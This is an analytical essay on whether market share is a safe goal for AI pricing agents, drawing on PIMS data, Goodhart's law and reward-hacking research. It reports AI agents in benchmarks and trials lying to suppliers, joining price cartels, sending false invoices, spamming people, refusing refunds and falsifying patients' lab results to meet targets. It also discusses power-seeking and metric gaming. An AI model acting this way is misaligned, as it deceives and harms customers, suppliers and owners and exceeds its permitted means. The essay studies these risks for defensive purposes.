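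GM's goal met these conditions poorly. It was visible enough while employees wore the pins, although WardsAuto reports that Wagoner had by then stopped giving public forecasts of share because the company kept missing them. But the pins didn't commit GM to anything, and it pursued the goal with discounts and interest-free loans, which other carmakers could match.

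## Why might the correlation mislead an AI agent told to raise market share?

An AI agent told to raise a firm's market share is in much the same position as a manager whose bonus depends on it. The case against giving it that goal has four steps:

1. The owner wants profit, and wants share only because it seems to bring profit.
2. In PIMS and later data, share went with profit among businesses whose managers also cared about profit.
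3. An agent whose only measure of success is share will gain it in whatever way is easiest.
4. The easiest way need not include whatever made the large businesses in the data profitable.

The fourth step can hold even if a larger share raises profit. The agent will still lose its owner money if the increase is smaller than the cost of gaining the share.

The third step is the most doubtful, since a capable agent might work out what its owner wants. But the agent's only reasons to avoid ruinous prices come from its training and instructions, whereas a manager with a bonus tied to market share has others, such as the fear of being fired. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measures necessarily puts too little effort into the qualities those measures omit. If market share is the only measure,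 the omitted qualities include the firm's costs.

### A price cut that doubles sales and halves profit

Suppose a firm sells a million electric drills a year at $100 each. A drill costs $80 to make, and the firm has $100 million invested, so it earns $20 million a year, an ROI of 20 per cent. Its rivals sell four million drills, also at $100. An agent that sets the firm's prices cuts the price to $85, and a million customers switch from the rivals, who keep charging $100.

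The firm's revenue rises to $170 million and its rivals' revenue falls to $300 million, so its share rises from 20 to 36 per cent (170 ÷ 470). But it now earns only $5 on each of two million drills, so profit falls to $10 million and ROI to 10 per cent. At the 1975 slope of half a point of ROI per point of share, a business with a 36 per cent share should have an ROI of 28 per cent. Even the pooled elasticity of 0.132 would imply a small rise, to almost 22 per cent. The example also assumes that the firm can double its output without building a factory, and ROI would be lower still if it had to build one.

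A believer in the share effect could reply that the extra share will lower the firm's costs. But even if the whole 1975 slope is a share effect and appears at once, sixteen more points of share add eight points of ROI, or $8 million a year. That brings profit to $18 million, still less than before the cut.

The cut could be profitable if the firm later raised its price. If it went back to $100 and kept 1.6 million of its two million customers, it would earn $32 million. But its share would fall from 36 to 32 per cent, so an agent judged only on share would leave the price at $85.

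A smaller price cut would have been a good idea. If every dollar off the price wins the same number of customers, and rivals still charge $100, the firm's options look like this:

| Price | Drills sold | Share | Actual ROI | ROI at the 1975 slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1.00m | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $97.50 | 1.17m | 23% | 20.4% | 21% |
| $85 | 2.00m | 36% | 10% | 28% |
| $80 | 2.33m | 41% | 0% | 31% |
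| $70 | 3.00m | 51% | −30% | 36% |
| $40 | 5.00m | 100% | −200% | 60% |

A manager who wanted profit would stop at $97.50, where both share and profit are higher than at the start. Anyone who saw only that first price cut would conclude that share was a good guide to profit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes a similar pattern in AI training. Early on, a higher score goes with better work, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs, for which the score is no longer a good guide to quality.

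### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People more often quote a later version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the law concerns patterns that are real, not spurious, but depend heavily on the institutions of the time when the data were collected. The correlation between share and profit is real, but it could easily be a pattern of this kind. It comes from corporations that presumably monitored each division's return, and it might not hold in a firm that monitored only share.

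*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The dispute over PIMS is mainly about the causal form of Goodhart's law, in which somebody's action changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. One version is "metric manipulation", which means setting the measure directly without changing anything else. If better products cause both share and profit, as many critics of PIMS argued, then a firm that cuts prices to gain share is manipulating the metric, because its products are no better than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good, but a model that learns to write longer answers won't necessarily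 be more informative.

Overlooking a common cause does harm only when someone tries to change market share. An investor who buys businesses that already have large shares also gets their better products, so share remains a useful guide. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore don't count this case as the causal form of Goodhart's law.

A share goal can lead to the other three forms too. The regressional form arises whenever a measure is imperfect. If an agent tries a hundred advertising campaigns and keeps the one that gained the most share, that campaign is probably good, but it probably also got lucky or gained share at unusually low profit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form to deal with, because one can expect less from the winner than its score suggests.

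The extremal form arises when optimisation moves a measure outside the range in which anyone observed the pattern. The average share in PIMS was around 20 per cent, so its records are a poor guide to what happens at 90 per cent. At that share, the firm may be dealing with competition authorities, and the last customers left to win may be those who like its drills least.

In the adversarial form, the measure fails because another party, not necessarily a hostile one, has its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this form what they call cobra effects, after a story that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. Someone who sets a goal for an agent is in the authorities' position, because the agent may manipulate the metric. An agent that buys share can therefore be an example of both the causal and the adversarial form.

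El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimising an imperfect measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values. They distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which optimisation remains useful because the goal takes extreme values more often than the gap does. An agent that could gain share only by improving the drills might well be in the benign case, but one that can sell below cost probably isn't, because it can raise share a long way while profit falls.

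### A proxy that works only for ordinary behaviour

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a proxy in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this without any claim about causes. In this field, a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The definition compares the optimised policy with a reference policy (called the "base policy" in the paper), such as the way people normally drive.

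A measure counts as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true goal in the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking then means that

true reward under the optimised policy < true reward under the reference policy

The first condition excludes measures that were never related to the goal. Under the second, a disappointing result doesn't count as hacking if it is still better than the reference policy would have achieved. An earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues was much stricter. It counted a proxy as safe only if it equalled the true goal multiplied by a constant, which hardly any measure that a firm uses would do.

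Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true goal is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. On the true measure, this was about 25 times worse than ordinary driving. The researchers tested five environments, including one that controlled insulin doses, and in all of them optimising the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy.

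In the PIMS case, the reference policy is the way established divisions of large, mostly American corporations were run. Their managers pursued share among other goals and had to report a return to head office, which could close or sell a division that kept losing money. *First to Market, First to Fail?* pointed out that the records also omit price-cutters that went bankrupt. All of this helped to keep share and profit correlated in the data. An agent whose only goal is share works without the managers' other goals or their duty to report a return.

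By this definition, the cut to $85 is reward hacking, because the firm earned $20 million under its old policy and now earns $10 million, but the cut to $97.50 is not. The definition doesn't fit PIMS exactly, because it compares situations and actions, while PIMS compared businesses. That difference makes the PIMS correlation an even weaker basis for a share goal. Even under the reference policy, businesses gaining share earned slightly less than those holding it steady.

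Laidlaw and colleagues also proved how far one can trust a proxy when behaviour changes:

gain in true goal ≥ (1 ÷ r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × D))

Here r is the correlation under the reference policy, and both gains are in standard deviations. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the new behaviour differs from the old. Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If D is 1.5, the true goal must rise by at least a third of a standard deviation. If D is 4, the right-hand side is negative, so the true goal may have fallen. If r were 0.4, D would have to stay below about 1.2 for the same gain in the proxy to guarantee any rise in the true goal. The theorem does not apply to an agent that does something the reference policy never did.

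### Four ways to gain the same share

The drill firm could also have reached 36 per cent without cutting its price. It could make a drill that is better but costs $85 to produce, and sell 1.81 million of them at $100. It could report that it competes only in drills for professional builders, in a market of $276 million instead of $500 million. Or it could obstruct its rivals, for example by paying shops not to stock their drills or by posting false reviews. If rivals also have a unit cost of $80, the results are as follows:

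| Route to 36% | Firm's yearly profit | Effect on rivals | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better drill | $27m, before development costs | Lose $16m | Get a better drill at the old price |
| Price cut to $85 | $10m | Lose $20m | Gain $15m to $30m |
| Narrower market definition | $20m | None | None |
| Obstruction, if customers switch | $36m, before its costs and any penalties | Lose $16m | Some get a drill they like less |
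| Obstruction, if customers don't switch | $20m, before its costs and any penalties | Lose $45m | 2.2 million people go without a drill |

With the better drill, the firm earns close to the 28 per cent that the 1975 slope implies. An agent judged only on share has no reason to prefer the drill, because all five rows have the same score. It will probably choose by speed and convenience. A better drill may take years to develop, while a price cut or a new market definition takes a minute.

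In General Electric's *2000 Annual Report* (2001), chief executive Jack Welch and his colleagues admit that managers had begun to define their markets more and more narrowly to meet his rule that each business be first or second. This was easy to do. For example, the firm's appliance business was third in North America overall but first in refrigerators and cookers, according to NYU Stern's teaching case *Jack Welch and General Electric* (2002).

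In 1995, a class of middle managers on a General Electric training course said the firm was missing opportunities by defining its markets too narrowly. That July, the company told its business leaders to define their markets so that they had a share of 10 per cent or less. General Electric itself calls the change a major factor in its faster growth in the late 1990s, but it was also buying more than 100 companies a year for part of that time. The new rule removed the reward for a narrow definition, but a manager could satisfy it just as easily by choosing a very wide one.

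Telling the agent to raise profit instead of share would not protect everyone, because the table also shows that obstruction is the most profitable route if customers switch and the firm isn't caught. An owner who wants to earn money only by lawful and decent means has to include that in the goal. The price cut is bad for the owner but good for customers, so an agent misled about profit does not necessarily harm the public.

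### Every gain is a rival's loss

The market shares of all sellers add up to 100 per cent, so one firm can gain a point only if others lose a point between them. Total profit isn't fixed, so every drill maker can earn more if twice as many people take up woodworking. Two agents working for competing drill makers could then both meet a profit goal, but at most one of them could take share from the other.

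Share also depends only on the ratio of a firm's revenue to its rivals' revenue. The drill firm can go from 20 to 21 per cent by selling 6 per cent more, or by making its rivals sell 6 per cent less. A rival's lost sale helps an agent with a profit goal only if it eventually brings the firm money, but it helps an agent with a share goal even if the customer buys from no one.

An instruction to gain more share also doesn't specify when to stop. "More profit" has no upper limit either, but profit already has costs subtracted from it, so a profit-seeking manager would stop cutting the price at $97.50. Share doesn't account for costs, so the instruction gives the agent no reason to stop before 100 per cent, which the firm in the example reaches by losing $200 million a year. *Strategies for High Market-Share Companies* (Bloom and Kotler, 1975), published the same year as the PIMS article, argued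 that some firms were already at or past the point where the expected costs and risks of more share outweighed the gains. A fixed target, such as 25 per cent, gives the agent a place to stop, but it could still get there by any of the routes above.

Some researchers worry that an agent with an open-ended goal would gather far more resources and influence than its owner intended. Money, customer data and shelf space would all help an agent sell more drills, and taking them from rivals would also reduce the rivals' sales. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) cites work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that gives a precise version of a related idea. If an AI uses resources as fully as possible for a goal that leaves out some of what people care about, the result can be catastrophic for them.

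This reasoning explains why power would be useful to such an agent. Whether a particular agent would seek it depends on what the agent can do, how far ahead it plans and how single-mindedly its training makes it pursue the goal. A program that can only set a price between $85 and $110 can't take over a supplier, though it can lose its owner money. The argument also applies to an agent told to earn profit, since more resources would help it too. The PIMS records aren't evidence for or against any of this. General Motors offered cheap loans in pursuit of its goal of 29 per cent.

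### What if the agent understands the point of the goal?

An intelligent agent might realise, as a competent human manager would, that nobody wants market share at a loss of $200 million. Today's AI systems know a great deal about business, so there is good reason to doubt that an agent must take its instructions literally. But several other things must also be true before the owner can rely on the agent's judgement.

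An agent may know that its owner wants profit and still pursue market share if its training rewarded share alone. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reviews studies in which AI agents in markets behaved worse once honesty and payoff diverged, though they presumably knew what honesty was.

Researchers have tried to build the distinction into the agent's goal. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes inverse reward design, in which the agent treats the stated goal as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. An owner who asks for more share is probably thinking of advertising and better drills, so the request is weak evidence that he would approve of selling below cost. The same paper proposes training an agent against a set of plausible proxies, each sufficiently correlated with the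 true goal. A better drill would do reasonably well on share, profit and customer satisfaction, while a drill priced at $40 would do well on only some of them.

Even an agent that sincerely wants profit has to work out how much a gain in share is worth. For that it needs the firm's costs, the capital each plan would use, and an estimate of share's effect on profitability, which researchers have not settled in decades of work. If the agent took the 1975 slope as that effect, it would value the sixteen points from the price cut at $8 million a year. It might well go ahead with the cut if it expected to win back the lost margin by raising the price later.

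Finally, some owners who set a sales goal want their agent to take it literally. In strategic delegation, an owner rewards its agent for sales so that a rival will cut its output. The rival won't do so if it knows that the agent treats every sales goal as a profit goal.

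## Is market share a usable goal for an AI agent, and within what limits?

The owner of the drill firm wants profit, but profit can take years to show whether an agent is doing well, because a better drill costs money long before it earns any. Sales figures arrive every week, and in many markets a firm can buy estimates of its rivals' sales soon afterwards. Market share therefore gives the owner an early sign of whether customers prefer the firm's drills.

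Judging the agent on this year's profit is also risky, because it could raise that figure by cancelling the next drill or by overcharging loyal customers until they leave. The payroll software firm that loses $100 on each new customer and earns it back from renewals would look worse the faster it grew. An agent with a share goal would keep signing up customers, but it would also sign up those likely to leave after the cheap first year.

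### Separating skill from the state of the market

Market share also removes the effect of events that hit every seller. If a recession cuts everyone's drill sales by a fifth, the firm sells 800,000 drills and its profit falls from $20 million to $16 million through no fault of the agent, but its share stays at 20 per cent.

Economists call this kind of comparison relative performance evaluation. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström showed that it helps an employer only if the same unobserved events affect everyone in the comparison. Competition between them has no value in itself. A simple model shows why:

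firm's result = agent's skill + market luck + firm's own luck

rival's result = rival's skill + market luck + rival's own luck

Subtracting a rival's result from the firm's removes the market luck they share but adds the rival's own luck. Suppose each firm's own luck has a variance of 4. If market luck has a variance of 9, the firm's result has a variance of 13, and the difference between the two firms' results has a variance of 8. But if market luck has a variance of only 1, the comparison raises the variance from 5 to 8. Comparing the firm with the average of four rivals works better because the rivals' own luck partly cancels out. The variance is then 4 + 4 ÷ 4, or 5, however much the market fluctuates.

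A human manager whose bonus depends on the economy will want higher pay to make up for the risk, and relative evaluation saves the employer some of that cost. An AI agent needs no such payment, but relative evaluation still helps the owner learn sooner whether the agent is any good. With a variance of 5 instead of 13, the owner needs about two-fifths as many months of results for the same precision.

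All this assumes that the agent can't change its rivals' results, but an agent that sets prices can. The cut from $100 to $85 costs the drill firm $10 million a year and its rivals $20 million between them. It also raises the firm's market share by sixteen points, so it counts in the agent's favour if the owner judges the agent on share. If the owner instead compares the firm's profit with its average rival's, the result depends on the number of rivals. With four equal rivals, each loses $5 million, which is less than the firm loses, so the cut counts against the agent. With a single large rival, the rival loses $10 million more than the firm, so the cut counts in the agent's favour.

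Rivals' profits are hard to get, since many firms publish them late or not at all. A simpler method is to adjust the profit target for the size of the market. If total drill sales fall by a fifth, the target falls from $20 million to $16 million. Like market share, the adjusted target allows for the recession, but it also counts the firm's costs, so it doesn't reward sales at a loss.

### Is profit a safer goal?

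A profit goal gives the agent no reason to cut the price to $85, unless it expects to recover the money later. It still rewards profitable misconduct, such as obstructing rivals, and it makes collusion more attractive than a share goal does. If all the drill makers agreed to charge $110 and lost no customers, the firm's profit would rise from $20 million to $30 million, but its share would stay at 20 per cent. An agent judged only on share would gain nothing from the agreement and could gain a lot by breaking it.

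No published experiment appears to have given some AI agents a market share target and others a profit target in the same market. Most simulations set profit as the goal, as the trading benchmark *Market-Bench* (2026) does. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) compares two sets of instructions, but both ask for long-run profit, and one merely adds that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) varied the goal but did not test market share. Sellers told to care about efficiency charged the lowest prices, in one condition too low to cover the cost of the more expensive treatment they sold. So an agent may well act on a stated goal even when that loses money.

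The experiment closest to giving an AI agent a market share target is in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou trained two small language models, Llama and Qwen, to write sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers compared two pitches at a time, and the training reinforced the one most of them preferred. This is close to rewarding unit share in a market with two sellers.

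In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. Llama then won about 56 per cent of contests against its untrained version, and the proportion of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, an increase of 14 per cent but only about three more pitches in a thousand. The abstract reports the 14 per cent alongside a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but that gain came from the other version of the training, in which misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent. Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.27 per cent, although its sales hardly increased.

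The pitches involved no prices or costs, so a model that earned a fixed profit on each sale would have had the same incentive to exaggerate. The experiment suggests that rewarding sales can encourage some deception whether the goal is market share or profit, but it doesn't show that share is the worse goal.

Agents with a pure profit goal also deceive. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, a model starts with $500, runs a vending machine for a year, and is told that only its final bank balance counts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, lied to suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price.

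None of the three colluded when they ran competing machines at the same location, whereas the earlier Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. High profit didn't require dishonesty. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, had the highest average final balance of any model, about $15,500, compared with about $9,200 for Opus 5.5.

Pricing experiments also suggest that collusion depends on the agents' setup as well as their goal. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), prices ranged from near the monopoly level to the competitive level across setups. Agents that received summaries of past prices and could see their rivals' prices tended to end up charging competitive prices.

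TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes that simulated misconduct may not carry over to real businesses. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending test and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. A model might lie more freely if it thinks no real people are involved, or it might behave better because it expects to be evaluated.

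Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial outside a simulation. The company gave each of seven agents $300 and a computer and told it to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. One agent, running on the model Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, which the company voided. Another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. A trial of seven agents over three days is too small to show how common such behaviour is.

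A performance target can also lead an agent to break rules in its instructions. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios in which a target conflicts with a rule. In one, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but finds only 30. One model overwrote the laboratory results of 25 other patients to make them qualify. Violation rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 per cent for Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs. The scenarios were designed to create such conflicts, so these rates don't predict how often agents would misbehave in ordinary work.

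### Six ways to limit a share goal

An owner who still wants to use share can limit the goal in several ways. The table shows what each does to three of the routes by which the drill firm could reach 36 per cent:

| Specification | Price cut to $85 | Narrower market definition | Obstructing rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue share instead of unit share | Still raises the score | Still raises the score | Still raises the score |
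| Market definition the agent can't alter | Still raises the score | Blocked | Still raises the score |
| Profit floor of $20 million | Blocked at present costs | Still raises the score | Still raises the score |
| Target of 25 per cent by a fixed date | Smaller cut | Smaller change | Less of it |
| Limits on permitted means | Blocked by a minimum price | Blocked | Blocked only if the owner foresees it |
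| Share reported but not rewarded | No reward for share | No reward | Rewarded if it raises profit |

**Revenue share.** Revenue share is a better target than unit share because a discount counts against it. Suppose the cut to $85 won only 100,000 customers from rivals instead of a million. Unit share would rise from 20 to 22 per cent, but revenue share would fall to about 19, so an agent judged on revenue share would leave the price alone. The agent would still make the original cut, because revenue share discourages only discounts that win too few customers to raise it. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that revenue share also predicts profit where unit share does not.

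The owner can fix the market definition by listing the products and sellers that count, and can take the figures from an outside data firm. The agent should not be able to edit the list or the figures, since the model in the clinical trial scenario could falsify the patients' results only because it had write access to the files. A fixed definition stops the agent from reaching 36 per cent by redefining the market, as General Electric's managers did to become first or second. The agent could still inflate the firm's own sales figures by shipping shops more drills than they need in December and taking them back in January. The definition also goes out of date. If builders start renting drills instead of buying them, the firm may keep its share of a market that its customers are leaving, so someone other than the agent has to review the list from time to time.

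If the owner sets a profit floor of $20 million, an agent that seeks share will cut the price to $95. The firm then sells 1.33 million drills at a profit of $15 each, for a total of $20 million, and has almost 26 per cent of the market. Its profit is only about $400,000 lower than at the most profitable price, $97.50.

The floor works much less well when conditions improve. Suppose the cost of a drill falls from $80 to $75. The most profitable price is now $95, which would earn $26.7 million. But the agent can cut the price to $85 and still make $20 million on two million drills, so it uses the whole saving to gain share. The owner would have to raise the floor whenever the firm could earn more. That requires knowing how much the firm could earn, which is the same difficulty that makes a profit target hard to set.

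A yearly profit floor can also block development of the better drill. If developing it cost $15 million before it brought in any sales, profit would fall to $5 million that year. To stay above the floor, the agent might cancel the project or save money elsewhere, for example by refusing refunds, as Opus 5.5 did in the vending simulation. A floor on the margin per drill avoids this problem but leaves the agent free to overspend on advertising.

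If the agent cuts the price to reach a 25 per cent market share, profit is about $20 million, the same as before. Reaching 30 per cent would lower it to $17.6 million. A sensible upper limit therefore prevents large losses, but to set one the owner needs some idea of what share is worth. The owner should give no credit for share above 25 per cent rather than forbid it, because an agent that must stay under the limit might turn customers away.

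A deadline ends the pressure to gain share, but it gives the agent a reason to cut prices just before share is measured. A December discount could bring forward purchases that customers would otherwise have made in January. Judging the agent on its average share over the year and a few months after the campaign ends would make such discounts less rewarding.

**Limits on means.** Software that rejects any price below $95 enforces that limit even if the agent would ignore the same rule in its instructions. Li and colleagues gave every agent explicit rules, and most models broke some of them. El and Zou found more misrepresentation after training even when they had told the models to stay truthful. Where possible, then, the owner should withhold the means of breaking a rule, for example by not giving the agent the power to sign exclusive contracts with shops or an account from which to post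 reviews.

The firm can't do without the remaining means, since an agent has to write to suppliers and describe the drills to customers. Software can't easily block an email that contains an invented quotation while allowing honest ones, but someone can check a sample of the emails against the firm's records. Andon Labs caught the vending agents in much the same way, by comparing what the agents told suppliers with figures the agents had already seen.

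The owner can instead give the agent a multi-year profit goal and use market share to check its work. If profit rises while share falls for several quarters, the agent may be overcharging loyal customers or neglecting new products. It may also have dropped unprofitable customers, so the owner would need to investigate before calling the fall in share a failure.

Keeping share out of the agent's instructions is probably wise, but it may not be enough. Li and colleagues tested two versions of each scenario, one that told the agent to reach the target and one that only said how much depended on it. Averaged over the 12 models, the violation rate was 33 per cent in the first version and 29 per cent in the second, so the softer wording made little difference. Share could have a similar effect if the agent knows its owner cares about it, and it would become a target again if the owner replaced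 the agent every time share fell.

This is the best of the six for most owners because it keeps share as an early warning without rewarding the agent for buying it. It still needs the limits on means, since a profit goal rewards profitable deception. It doesn't suit an owner who uses strategic delegation, which depends on rewarding sales.

### Where extra share is more likely to pay

A share goal is easier to defend in some markets than in others. Bhattacharya and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence:

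| Stronger association with profit | Weaker or negative association |
|---|---|
| Customers find it costly to switch supplier | Customers can switch easily |
| The firm is young | The firm is old |
| It sells to consumers | It sells to other businesses |
| It sells services, other than banking | It is a bank |
| A few firms dominate the market | The market has many small sellers |
| | It is a niche firm, or gained its share by cutting prices |

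Market share led to profit through market power, perceived quality and efficiency, and all three routes were stronger in consumer markets. In concentrated markets, the difference in how share affected profit came through market power. Older firms gained less from customers treating popularity as a sign of quality, perhaps because customers already knew them.

When firms bought share, its usual links with market power and efficiency weakened sharply. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in demand disrupts production and delivery. If so, the drill example makes the price cut look better than it would be, because it assumes the firm can double its output at the same cost per drill.

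The study also tested Armstrong and Collopy's idea that firms preoccupied with their rivals earn less from market share, using the language of annual reports to measure the preoccupation. More preoccupied firms tended to have larger shares, but controlling for this hardly changed the relationship between share and profit, which counts against the idea that such firms distort the estimates. The result doesn't show what happens when an owner adopts a share target, because a firm can write about its rivals without paying anyone to beat them.

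A young payroll software company meets several of the favourable conditions, while an established maker of ordinary drills meets few. Even at the software company, an agent would have to gain the share for less than it was worth. Two of the favourable conditions, high switching costs and few sellers, also make it easier for a firm to overcharge its customers, which is one reason competition authorities look at large shares.

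### Competition law

A large market share is legal, but it counts as evidence of dominance, and some conduct that is legal for a small firm is illegal for a dominant one. The European Union's Court of Justice held in the AKZO case of 1991 that a share of 50 per cent is normally enough to show dominance. American courts rarely find monopoly power below that level. The drill firm would pass 50 per cent by charging $70, and it would also lose $10 on every drill at that price.

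US law makes it hard to win a case over low prices alone. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), the Supreme Court required proof that the firm had priced below an appropriate measure of its costs and had a realistic prospect of recovering its losses later. At $85, the drill firm's price is still above its cost of $80, so a case against it would fail the first requirement. At $70, the outcome would depend on whether the firm could later raise the price without attracting new drill makers.

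An agent that sells below cost with no prospect of recovering the losses is therefore unlikely to break this rule, though it wastes its owner's money. If the owner defends the losses by promising higher prices once rivals have gone, the owner is making the same claim that the plaintiff has to prove.

EU law is stricter with dominant firms. In a 2009 judgment on France Télécom's broadband prices, the Court of Justice ruled that the European Commission did not have to prove that the firm could recover its losses. Under the AKZO judgment, prices below average variable cost are presumed abusive. Prices above that but below average total cost are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. An instruction to take customers from a particular rival could be evidence of such a plan, and so could the agent's own notes. In the vending simulation, Grok 4.7 wrote down a policy of hiding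 duplicate shipments from suppliers.

Price-fixing agreements between competitors are illegal even for firms with small market shares. The cartels that Claude Opus 5 joined would have put a real owner at legal risk, even if the owner had only one vending machine.
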